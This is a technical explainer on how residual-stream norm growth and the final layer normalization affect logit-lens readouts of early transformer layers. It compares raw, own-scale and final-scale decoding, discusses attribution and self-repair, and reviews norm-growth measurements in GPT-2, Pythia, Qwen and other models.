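# Residual-stream norm growth and the final layer normalization in early-layer decoding

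## The residual stream, the final normalization and the logit lens

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes the text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that might come next. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such models, often apply this conversion to the vectors from an earlier layer, such as layer 5 or layer 20, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens. Its readouts tend to be poor in early layers and to match the model's actual output in late layers. This does not necessarily mean that the prediction itself forms late, because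 the vectors grow longer with depth and the conversion includes a normalization step whose parameters were fitted in training only to the last layer's vectors.

### The residual stream

Let $h_l$ be the vector at one token position after $l$ layers. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes an update $F_l(h_l)$ and adds it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After $L$ layers it holds the token's initial vector (its embedding) plus everything that every layer has written:

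$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(h_l)$$

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information by reading from it and adding to it. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

The update has two parts. An attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions (so $F_l$ depends on their vectors too, which the notation hides), and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. In a pre-norm transformer, one layer runs as follows:

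1. Normalize a copy of $h_l$ and feed the copy to the attention sublayer.
2. Add the attention output to $h_l$.
3. Normalize a copy of this sum and feed the copy to the MLP.
4. Add the MLP output. The result is $h_{l+1}$.

Pre-norm models normalize only the copies of the stream that the sublayers read, so the stream itself stays unnormalized and nothing limits its size. The original transformer was post-norm: it normalized the stream after every addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains that post-norm models have large gradients near the output layer at initialization and need a careful warm-up phase with a tiny learning rate. Pre-norm models have well-behaved gradients and can train without the warm-up. Because their stream reaches the end unnormalized, they apply a final normalization just before prediction "to control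 the magnitude of final outputs" (*A Survey of Transformers*, 2021).

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes pre-norm as a prevalent choice, but reports that its hidden states can grow exponentially over the layers. It also describes a newer arrangement, Peri-LN, which also normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

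The final normalization is one of two operations. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one. For a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes the mean $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ of those coordinates, and then

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

where $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ each contain $d$ learned numbers. LayerNorm computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh for every vector, whereas $g$ and $b$ are the same for every vector once training ends.

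The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and standard deviation about 2.24, so LayerNorm standardizes it to roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) before applying gain and bias. The vector (30, 10, −10, −30) gives the same result, because LayerNorm discards the overall size of its input and keeps the pattern.

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a simpler operation that leaves out the mean and the bias:

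$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Meta's open-weight Llama models use this version. Skipping the mean subtraction makes little difference for most models. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) show that subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1). They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the internal vectors and that direction. In six of the models the average angle was within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, so subtracting the mean would remove almost nothing. The exception was GPT-2 XL, the model on which the logit lens was first used, with an average angle of 101 degrees.

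Both operations bring every vector to the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, before applying the gain. For GPT-2 XL, which has 1,600 coordinates, this length is 40. Gupta and colleagues describe the further change from gain and bias as marginal, but their own averages don't fit this description well. After the first normalization in each layer, vectors had a mean length of 6.7 in GPT-Neo 1.3B, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 45, and 80 in Pythia 6.9B, where $\sqrt{d}$ is 64. These figures are for the normalizations inside the layers, not the final one, but they are a reason not to assume that the learned parameters have little effect.

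Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their framework, arguing that one can fold it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This simplification is fair for many purposes, but not for comparing readouts from different depths, because the scaling varies with depth.

### From the last vector to a prediction

The unembedding $W_U$ is a matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the normalized final state gives one score per token, the logit:

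$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}_f(h_L)$$

Here $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ is the final normalization with its own gain and bias. A token's logit is high when the normalized state points in the same direction as that token's row. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If every difference doubles, the ranking of the tokens does not change, but the distribution becomes more concentrated.

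### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same two steps to an intermediate state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}_f(h_l)$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) explains that the final state equals $h_l$ plus the updates of all the later layers, and that the logit lens sets those updates to zero. (The paper's own tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.) This explanation depends on the pre-norm design, in which the stream is a plain sum. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) therefore had to adapt the method for a post-norm chess-playing transformer, switching off the later sublayers while keeping the normalizations between them.

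The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 post titled *interpreting GPT*, which studied OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn the final vectors into token scores. Since the vectors at both ends can be translated into tokens, nostalgebraist tried translating the ones in between. A commenter later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had described essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

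The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, while the abstract has "billion". After "aut", the early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". The model's final top choice usually ranked high by the middle layers, but in a passage that repeated a phrase containing "plasma", the second "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers.

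This observation, made in 2020 on one small family of models, did not carry over cleanly to the next. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that the lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family of similar design, and had tried a variant that kept the last transformer layer in the decoder. Belrose and colleagues judge that variant only partly successful.

The logit lens depends on a model keeping roughly the same coordinates from layer to layer. A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes but rotate its vectors by an arbitrary amount at every layer. The information would still be there, but the unembedding would turn it into gibberish. The post gives two reasons why real models do not drift like this. Adding updates to a stream makes it easy to leave the coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over a few big ones. These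 are reasons to expect some continuity between layers, but they do not guarantee that a state from layer 3 suits a decoder built for layer 48.

### More than one logit lens

The plots in the 2020 post did not use the formula above. nostalgebraist describes taking the activations after layer norm "but before the learned point-wise transformation", so they were standardized but had no gain or bias applied. A gain and bias fitted to the wrong layer therefore cannot have caused the nonsense decoded from early layers. Omitting the gain and bias may have caused some of it, since GPT-2's real output passes through both.

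In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist gave the length of the standardized vectors as 1, but standardization sets their variance to 1, which makes their length 40 in this model. Dividing the logits by 40 would turn a sharp distribution into a nearly flat one.

Later papers compute the logit lens in different ways. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies the complete final normalization and then the unembedding, as Belrose and colleagues do. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the lens as $W_U h_l$, with no normalization, which is raw decoding. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies "the corresponding normalization" to any state that has not already been normalized, which could mean the final normalization or that of the next sublayer. The standard version applies the complete final normalization, and it is a form of own-scale decoding because it divides each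 state by that state's own size.

### Late alignment, and a confound

Late alignment is the finding, now familiar in recent work, that intermediate readouts agree with the model's output mainly in the later layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the logit lens highly informative for the final third of a network and says that early layers often yield gibberish. *PatchLens* (2026) describes early readouts as surface-level or apparently unrelated continuations and says that readouts converge on the final answer later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that very frequent tokens dominate the early predictions and that rarer, more fitting ones replace them with depth. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models handle writing systems, analyzes only the last ten layers because earlier readouts can be poorly calibrated.

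This finding is somewhat stronger than the 2020 post's report that GPT-2's distributions often came close to the final one well before the last layer. What counts as "late" depends on the model and on the measure of agreement.

The textbook's explanation is that an early state may hold low-level information, such as position, in directions to which the unembedding does not respond. That is plausible, but it leaves out the normalization. In an ordinary forward pass only the last state goes through $\mathrm{Norm}_f$, so training fits its gain and bias only to last-layer states. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) observed more generally that gain and bias are learned from the training data and do not account for how other inputs are distributed. That paper was concerned with ordinary overfitting, and on six of its eight datasets the models did no worse without gain and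 bias. An early-layer state differs more from the inputs $\mathrm{Norm}_f$ was trained on than the last-layer state of a new sentence does.

Early states differ from final ones in at least two ways. First, their norms are usually smaller. Heimersheim and Turner, in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (2023), found that norms in GPT-2 XL grow by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network. Second, Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of hidden states (which coordinates vary, and which vary together) drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer.

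The difference in size matters because normalization removes it. In a normal run, an early layer's output reaches the unembedding as part of a much larger sum and is divided by the size of that sum. Under the logit lens, the early state is divided by its own small size. The lens therefore shows early content at a larger scale than it ever has in the model's own output.

This makes depth a confounded variable. With the logit lens, going from layer 5 to layer 40 changes what the state contains, but it also changes how strongly the decoder rescales the state and how well the fitted gain and bias suit it. If the readout starts to make sense at layer 40, either kind of change could be the reason.

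## What normalizing an early state does to its logits

Part of the answer follows from the definition of the final normalization, without any experiment. That definition determines how an early state's logits change with the state's size and how much larger those logits are under the logit lens than in the state's share of the model's real output.

### Scale invariance

Multiply a state $h$ by a positive number $\alpha$. Its root mean square grows by the same factor:

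$$\mathrm{RMS}(\alpha h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha^2 h_i^2} = \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)$$

The factor therefore appears above and below the fraction line in RMSNorm, and cancels:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha h) = g \odot \frac{\alpha h}{\alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)} = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)$$

Zhang and Sennrich pointed out this invariance when they introduced RMSNorm. *DyLLM* (2026), a paper on faster inference for diffusion language models, proves that the invariance still holds when a linear map comes before the normalization. LayerNorm has the same property, because scaling a vector scales its mean and standard deviation by the same factor.

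The standard logit lens therefore returns the same logits for an early state and for that state multiplied by five or a thousand. Rescaling early states to the norm of final ones before applying the lens would not change the logits. If a standard readout from layer 5 is nonsense, the vector's small norm alone does not explain it.

The cancellation is exact only without the small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator. *LENS* (2026), which proposes a learnable replacement for normalization layers, writes out both operations with $\epsilon$ included. If $s$ is the root mean square that the normalization divides by, the constant multiplies the result by $\sqrt{s^2/(s^2+\epsilon)}$. GPT-2 uses $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$. A GPT-2 XL state of norm 100 has $s = 2.5$, and the result shrinks by less than one part in a million. At $s = 0.01$ it shrinks by about 5%, and at $s = 0.003$ by about 30%. The constant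 matters only for states whose typical coordinate is around 0.01 or smaller, where it makes the readout slightly flatter.

### Raw, own-scale and final-scale decoding

Raw decoding, $W_U h_l$, has no such invariance. Multiplying the state by $\alpha$ multiplies every logit by $\alpha$, and the softmax then gives

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\alpha z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\alpha z_s}}$$

This is the formula for a softmax with temperature $1/\alpha$. The temperature divides all the logits, so a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the top tokens. *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) makes this argument for neural classifiers in general, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) adds that it holds exactly only if the classifier's last layer has no bias.

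Raw readouts therefore become more confident with depth just because the stream's norm grows. Suppose a GPT-2 XL state has norm 100 at an early layer and norm 488 at a late one, with no change in direction. Its RMS rises from 2.5 to 12.2. Raw decoding would rank the tokens identically at both layers, but the logit gaps would be almost five times as large at the later one. Raw entropy would fall with depth, which could be misread as a prediction forming across the layers, even though the state's direction had not changed.

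Normalization can take its divisor from two places, and a single notation covers both. Let $\tilde{h}$ be the part of the state that the normalization rescales, which is $h$ itself for RMSNorm and $h$ minus its mean for LayerNorm. Let $s(h)$ be the root mean square of $\tilde{h}$. Then

$$\mathrm{Norm}_f(h) = g \odot \frac{\tilde{h}}{s(h)} + b$$

with $b = 0$ for RMSNorm. Own-scale decoding divides the early state by $s(h_l)$. Final-scale decoding divides it by $s(h_L)$, the divisor that the model really used at the end of the same forward pass.

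| Decoding | Logits for $h_l$ | Effect of multiplying $h_l$ by $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | $W_U h_l$ | Multiplies every logit by $\alpha$ |
| Own-scale | $W_U\left(g \odot \tilde{h}_l / s(h_l) + b\right)$ | None |
| Final-scale | $W_U\left(g \odot \tilde{h}_l / s(h_L) + b\right)$ | Multiplies the state's part by $\alpha$ and leaves the bias part alone |

At the last layer, $s(h_l) = s(h_L)$, so own-scale and final-scale decoding both reproduce the model's output. Raw decoding doesn't, because it omits the gain, the bias and the division.

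Let $c = W_U b$ be the constant that the bias adds to the logits. It has one entry per token and is the same for every input. (If the unembedding has a bias of its own, $c$ includes that too.) Subtracting $c$ from the final-scale logits leaves

$$z^{\mathrm{final}} - c = \frac{W_U(g \odot \tilde{h}_l)}{s(h_L)}$$

and the own-scale logits have the same numerator over $s(h_l)$. Hence

$$z^{\mathrm{own}} - c = \frac{s(h_L)}{s(h_l)}\,\left(z^{\mathrm{final}} - c\right)$$

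Apart from the constant, the standard logit lens multiplies an early state's contribution to the output by $r$, the ratio of the final size to the early size. This ratio approaches 1 towards the end of the network, so the enlargement is greatest in the earliest layers.

Raw logits do not fit this identity exactly, because the gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number. Raw decoding can therefore rank tokens differently from the other two methods. If the gain is first multiplied into the columns of $W_U$, raw decoding of an RMSNorm model equals final-scale decoding times $s(h_L)$, and all three rankings agree. This agreement does not show how well a gain fitted to the last layer suits an early state.

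### A factor of 4.9 in GPT-2 XL

At the growth rate that Heimersheim and Turner found in GPT-2 XL, the norm increases by a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$ from layer 5 to layer 41. This example treats layer 41 as if it were the last and uses the norm in place of the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides by. Using the norm changes little, since the average angle of 101 degrees that Gupta and colleagues measured in this model means that the mean accounts for only about 4% of a vector's squared length.

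Suppose own-scale decoding at layer 5 puts one token 2 logits ahead of another, so the odds between them are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ to 1. At the final scale, the gap is $2/4.9 \approx 0.41$, and the odds are about 1.5 to 1. Without a bias, the same token leads in both readouts, but the preference looks much weaker at the final scale.

With a whole vocabulary the difference is far greater. If one token leads each of GPT-2's other 50,256 tokens by 14 logits at the state's own scale, the softmax gives it a probability of 96%. At the final scale the lead is 2.9 logits, and the probability falls to about 0.035% because the other tokens together outweigh it. The token still ranks first, but a researcher who reads the first probability would report that the model had already found its answer at layer 5, while one who reads the second would see almost no preference.

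If there is no bias, own-scale and final-scale decoding therefore give the same results for the rank of the correct token, whether the top token matches the model's, and the overlap between two top-ten lists. They give different probabilities and entropy, and the entropy is lower at the own scale whenever $r$ exceeds 1 and the logits are not all equal.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, can also rise or fall. Suppose a model's final output gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. If the layer-5 readout wrongly favours B by 2 logits at its own scale, its divergence from the output is 1.60 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). At the final scale, the same mistake gives a divergence of only 0.55, because the readout's probabilities are closer to even. If the readout rightly favours A by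 2 logits, the divergence is 0.002 at its own scale and 0.22 at the final scale. Own-scale decoding exaggerates both early mistakes and early successes, so a curve of KL divergence against depth reflects this exaggeration as well as the content of the states.

### Where a bias changes the ranking

With a LayerNorm bias, the state's own scale and the final scale can rank tokens differently, because the bias adds the same $c$ to the logits whatever the size of the state. For a pair of tokens, let $x$ be the logit gap in favour of token A that comes from the state at its own scale, and $k$ the gap that comes from the bias. The total gap is $x + k$ at the state's own scale and $x/r + k$ at the final scale.

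If $x = 2$ and $k = -1$, token A leads by 1 at the state's own scale. At the final scale, with $r = 4.9$, the gap is $0.41 - 1 = -0.59$, so token B leads. More generally, the order flips when the bias opposes the state and $|k|$ is between $|x|/r$ and $|x|$. For layer 5 in the example, that range runs from about a fifth of the state's gap to all of it. The range narrows with depth and is empty at the last layer.

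For very small early states, $x/r$ approaches zero and final-scale logits approach $c$, so the top tokens are the ones the bias favours, whatever the text. This is a reason to leave the bias out of final-scale decoding, since no layer wrote it into the stream, but the model's real output includes the bias, which is a reason to keep it. Either choice is reasonable, but two studies that choose differently can report different top tokens for the same early state.

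The documentation of TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, describes the logit lens projection as valid with or without bias terms. The relevant notes appear in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), an annotated listing of the library's code. For the version without bias terms, they recommend an option that multiplies the gain into $W_U$ and moves the normalization bias into the unembedding bias. The final normalization then has no learned parameters, and the bias can be left out in one step. With that option on and the bias omitted, own-scale and final-scale decoding must give the same ranking.

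### Frozen scales in direct logit attribution

Final-scale decoding may look like an unusual choice next to the standard lens, but it is ordinary practice in a neighbouring method. Direct logit attribution splits the model's final logits into contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP. It relies on the fact that the final state is a sum. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* shows the step explicitly. This 2025 paper replaces RMSNorm by a scaling factor $\mathbf{s}$, taken from the complete final state, and moves it inside the sum over modules:

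$$z = \sum_i W_U\left(\mathbf{s} \odot z^{(i)}\right)$$

Here $z^{(i)}$ is what module $i$ wrote into the stream. The equation is exact for a given forward pass because every term uses the same $\mathbf{s}$. If each module's output were normalized separately, all the outputs would have the same length, so a negligible write would count as much as a dominant one, and the contributions would no longer add up to the logits.

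TransformerLens follows this convention. Its function `logit_attrs` divides every component by the scale that the final normalization used in the recorded run because, according to the code's comments, that scale is global across the whole residual stream. For LayerNorm models, the function first subtracts each component's mean. This subtraction is linear, so the centered components still add up to the centered total.

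The library's logit lens now uses own-scale decoding when the user asks `accumulated_resid` for normalized running totals through the end of the network. The 2026 code applies the final normalization afresh to the total at each layer. If the user stops at layer 10, the function instead divides every total by the recorded scale of layer 10's input normalization.

The older documentation page, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, describes only the recorded scale and lists no option to recompute it. If the function followed that description, the library's "logit lens" used to be final-scale decoding, and the same script would now give more confident predictions at early layers. Both versions of the documentation print the same example, in which an eight-layer toy model completes "Why did the chicken cross the", with the same ranks for " road": 4,442 at the start, 382 after one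 layer, 1,160 after three, 78 after six and 6 at the end. The example leaves out the bias, so the ranks should be the same at either scale, and matching ranks are only weak evidence that anyone reran the example after the change.

Some attribution work leaves out the division. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) look for attention heads that retrieve facts from a long prompt. They score each head by the dot product of its output with the correct token's row of $W_U$, without applying the final normalization. At any one step of text generation, the divisor is the same for every head, so omitting it cannot change their ranking, but omitting the gain can. Their final score averages over many steps and prompts without rescaling, so steps where the final state has a large norm count for more than they should. The method still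 seems to work. On the language model Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000, compared with 0.292 for the best competing method.

#### Freezing the scale and removing a component

A frozen-scale contribution is a share of an existing total. It does not give the change in the logits that would follow if the component were absent, since the final state would then have a different size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work this out for a head in the last layer, where nothing downstream can react. Let $S$ be the final scale in the normal run and $S'$ the scale after the researchers replace the head's output. If $\Delta$ is the change in the head's frozen-scale contribution, the new logit is $(S/S')(z + \Delta)$, and so

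$$z' - z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

The first term can be large because it multiplies the whole logit. Suppose a correct token has a logit of 15, and one head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head reduces the final scale by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. An experimenter who looked only at this drop would conclude that the head mattered less than half as much as its direct contribution suggests.

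Rushing and Nanda observed this pattern in a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They examined the 2% of tokens on which the head contributed most. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. Across several models, they estimate that changes of scale compensate for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They present this as a rough figure because it depends on limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100.

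They also subtract the mean logit over all tokens before comparing logits, since only differences between logits affect the softmax. The same step is useful when comparing decodings, because a change in one token's raw logit means little unless we know how the others changed.

The identity linking the two lenses applies the same calculation to a whole stretch of the network. Own-scale decoding at layer 5 corresponds to deleting every later write and letting the final normalization adjust to the smaller state that remains. Final-scale decoding removes the content of those writes but keeps the size they produced. Own-scale decoding therefore gives the logits of a truncated model, while final-scale decoding gives the early state's contribution to the full model's logits, so neither is a corrected version of the other.

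Logits computed at either scale do not necessarily show what the model was "going to" predict at layer 5. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note, observes that a change to an early state alters every later write in ways that the change's size and direction do not predict, because the MLPs and normalizations are non-linear. On this view, the fact that the stream is a sum does not establish that the logit lens is valid, so its validity has to be shown empirically.

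### Why scale and direction move together

Own-scale decoding removes the size of the early state from the readout, but it cannot undo any change in direction between that state and the final one. In a pre-norm transformer, the residual stream's norm grows only because layers add vectors to it, and those vectors also change its direction unless they point along the existing state.

Suppose a token's unembedding row has length 1 and a state of norm 100 has a projection of 10 on that row, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.10. If later layers write only at right angles to the row and raise the norm to 488, the projection is still 10, but the cosine falls to 0.02. The token's normalized logit is proportional to the cosine, so it also falls by a factor of 4.9. To keep the cosine at 0.10 at that norm, the later layers would have to write another 39 units along the row.

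The same bookkeeping applies to the state as a whole. Let $u$ be the sum of all later writes, so that $h_L = h_l + u$, and let $p$ be the length of the part of $u$ that runs along $h_l$, measured in units of $h_l$'s own length (negative if it points backwards). If $r$ is the ratio of the norms, then

$$\cos(h_l, h_L) = \frac{1 + p}{r}$$

With $r = 4.9$, the two states point the same way only if $p = 3.9$, that is, if the later layers write almost four more copies of the early state and nothing else. If the sum of their writes is orthogonal to the early state, $p$ is 0, the cosine is 0.2, and the final state lies 78 degrees from the early one. There would then be little reason to expect own-scale decoding of the early state to agree with the output, even though the decoder has corrected perfectly for size.

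The residual stream can change direction substantially even when its norm grows only modestly. A layer that lengthens the stream by 4.5% might add a parallel vector 4.5% as long as the stream, which leaves its direction unchanged, or a perpendicular vector 30% as long, which turns it by 17 degrees. A layer can also turn the stream without lengthening it, by cancelling part of what is there. Norms alone cannot distinguish between these cases, so showing how much of the late agreement comes from scale also requires measurements of direction.

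Mazaheri (2026) argues in *Gathered, Not Admitted* that the two are separable. He shows that for any positive numbers $a_l$, one can build a network that computes exactly the same function but whose state after layer $l$ is $a_l h_l$. The construction rescales what each layer writes and multiplies the running total between layers. This doesn't affect the sublayers, because each reads the stream through a normalization. He checked this on the open model Qwen3.5-9B by doubling all states from layer 20 onwards. In 32-bit arithmetic no logit changed by more than $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, but in a common 16-bit format the results drifted by about 3%, so tests of scale invariance at low precision may be unreliable.

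One can therefore change the growth curve at will without changing any state's direction or the model's behaviour. This rescaling changes final-scale readouts but not own-scale readouts. For a layer-10 state in the doubled network, the final scale is twice as large, so the logits are half as large unless the readout also includes the multiplier that now lies between layer 10 and the output. The tuned lens would need refitting because its learned bias doesn't grow with the state.

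This is a good reason not to treat a norm curve alone as a fact about what the model computes. It is a weaker objection to comparing scale and direction in existing models. As Mazaheri notes, an ordinary pre-norm transformer has no multiplier on the running total. Each layer adds its output to the stream with a weight of exactly 1, so later layers can dilute an early write only by adding larger ones. This gives $r$ a definite meaning, the amount of dilution.

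### The gradient of a normalized logit

The derivative of a logit with respect to the state shows the same dependence on direction. For RMSNorm, let $w_t$ be token $t$'s row of $W_U$ and let $v_t = g \odot w_t$ be that row weighted by the gain. The logit is $z_t = v_t \cdot h / s$, where $s = \mathrm{RMS}(h)$. Since $s^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 / d$, the gradient of $s$ is $h/(ds)$, and the quotient rule gives

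$$\nabla_h z_t = \frac{1}{s}\left(v_t - \frac{v_t \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h\right)$$

The second term in the bracket is the projection of $v_t$ onto $h$. Subtracting it leaves the part of $v_t$ at right angles to the state, as the dot product confirms:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h z_t = \frac{1}{s}\left(v_t \cdot h - v_t \cdot h\right) = 0$$

The gradient of the logit $z_t$ has no component along the activation $h$, because the logit is scale-invariant and moving a short distance along $h$ changes only its length. The same holds with LayerNorm, where the gradient is also orthogonal to the vector $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. With $\epsilon$ in the denominator, a tiny component along $h$ remains, and $h \cdot \nabla_h z_t$ equals $z_t\,\epsilon/(s^2 + \epsilon)$ instead of zero.

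For example, let $h = (3, 4)$ and $v_t = (1, 0)$. The RMS is 3.54 and the logit is 0.85. Although $v_t$ is nonzero only in the first coordinate, the logit's gradient with respect to $h$ is $(0.18, -0.14)$. The logit rises if the first coordinate grows or the second shrinks, because both changes turn the state towards $v_t$.

Freezing the scale gives a different derivative, $v_t/s$, which keeps the component along $h$. If a layer lengthens the stream by 4.5% without changing its direction, frozen-scale attribution assigns that layer about 4.3% of every logit, excluding the bias. Yet deleting the layer changes no logit, because the normalization fully compensates for the loss. Real writes lie between this case and a write at right angles to the stream, and the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured is a milder form of this compensation.

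Because the gradient has a factor of $1/s$, adding the same vector would move a state's own-scale logits 4.9 times as much at layer 5 as at layer 41 if the two states pointed the same way. The change in an early logit-lens readout after an intervention is therefore a poor guide to how much the same addition would directly move the final output.

Mazaheri encountered the missing component when he wanted to remove a concept from a state. His decoder multiplies the state by an averaged linear map before the final normalization, and becomes the logit lens if that map is the identity. Projecting out the exact gradient of the concept's logit would have removed nothing, since the state has no component in that direction. He instead projected out the concept's unembedding row, carried back through the linear map without the correction for normalization. At layer 39 of Qwen3.6-27B, this reduced by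 11 to 19 percentage points how often a state copied from another prompt steered the answer. Removing a component of the same length along a random direction had almost no effect.

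## How residual-stream norms grow with depth, and why

How much own-scale decoding enlarges an early readout depends on $r$, the ratio of the final norm to the early one. The examples so far took $r$ from one growth rate in one model, but norms in other models follow different curves, some of them not exponential. The cause of the growth also matters, because it bears on whether the layers only lengthen the residual vector or also change its direction.

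### GPT-2 and other early open models

Heimersheim and Turner ran GPT-2 XL on a few dozen strings, most of which GPT-4 had written to resemble GPT-2's training data. They recorded the norm after every layer at every position except the first. The 4.5% growth per layer in the earlier examples comes from layers 5 to 41 of these runs.

In GPT-2 XL, the residual-stream norm grew by a roughly constant factor per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, so "exponential" is a fair description of that stretch. If every layer had instead added the same amount to the norm, starting from zero, the factor would have fallen from 1.20 between layers 5 and 6 to 1.025 between layers 40 and 41. If the norm had grown with the square root of depth, the factor would have fallen from about 1.10 to 1.01. The norm grew faster in the first few layers, so the description does not apply there.

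Most of the other models they tested also had long stretches of exponential growth. In the smallest GPT-2 models, distilGPT2 and GPT-2 small, growth was faster than exponential, so the growth factor itself rose with depth. In some models from EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab behind GPT-Neo and Pythia, the norm fell near the end (in the last two layers, according to a commenter on the post). Just before such a fall, the state is longer than the final one, so $r$ is below 1 and the logit lens makes the state's contribution look smaller than it is.

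The norm at the first position, which in these runs always held an end-of-text marker, followed a different curve. It rose steeply in the first layers, stayed far above the norms of other tokens, and fell again towards the last layers. Padding tokens, which fill up short prompts, had similar norm curves. Heimersheim and Turner left both out of their averages.

This exception still affects measurements on newer models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) recomputed its main estimate of effective depth without position 0 and with other corrections for norm. The results changed substantially for Gemma-3-12B and for some Llama and Qwen models, although the overall conclusion held. A norm curve averaged over all positions can likewise mix two quite different curves, one for position 0 and one for the other positions.

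### Later open models

Recent papers often mention norm growth in passing and give only two end points, which don't show the shape of the curve. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) plots the curve for a pre-norm model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, and describes the growth as near-exponential.

They also found that part of the early growth depends on the norm of the embeddings, which was about 2. When the researchers normalized the embeddings to a norm of about 45, the early part of the curve flattened, but perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose slightly, from about 10.8 to about 11.2. The steep early growth was therefore not an unavoidable result of the pre-norm design, at least in this model.

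*The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) measured hidden-state norms in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, as they generated reasoning text. Norms stayed fairly stable through the first three quarters of the layers and rose sharply in the last quarter. The paper used the same three-quarter boundary for every model size, so the position of the rise is approximate. In a model like this, $r$ hardly changes over most of the depth and then drops to 1 in the last quarter, where intermediate readouts usually come to agree with the output. An exponential curve would spread the same change over all the layers.

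A single growth rate can hide such a step. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports the following growth for three models over the layers it analysed:

| Model | Total growth | Growth factor per layer | Layers needed at that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 | 1.111 | 13.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 | 1.077 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 | 1.326 | 5.3 |

The last column gives the calculated number of layers that would produce the total growth if the factor were constant. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so its factor cannot have been constant if both figures cover the same range. This fits Heimersheim and Turner's finding that its norm grows faster than exponentially. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so either the analysed range was short or a few large jumps raised the average.

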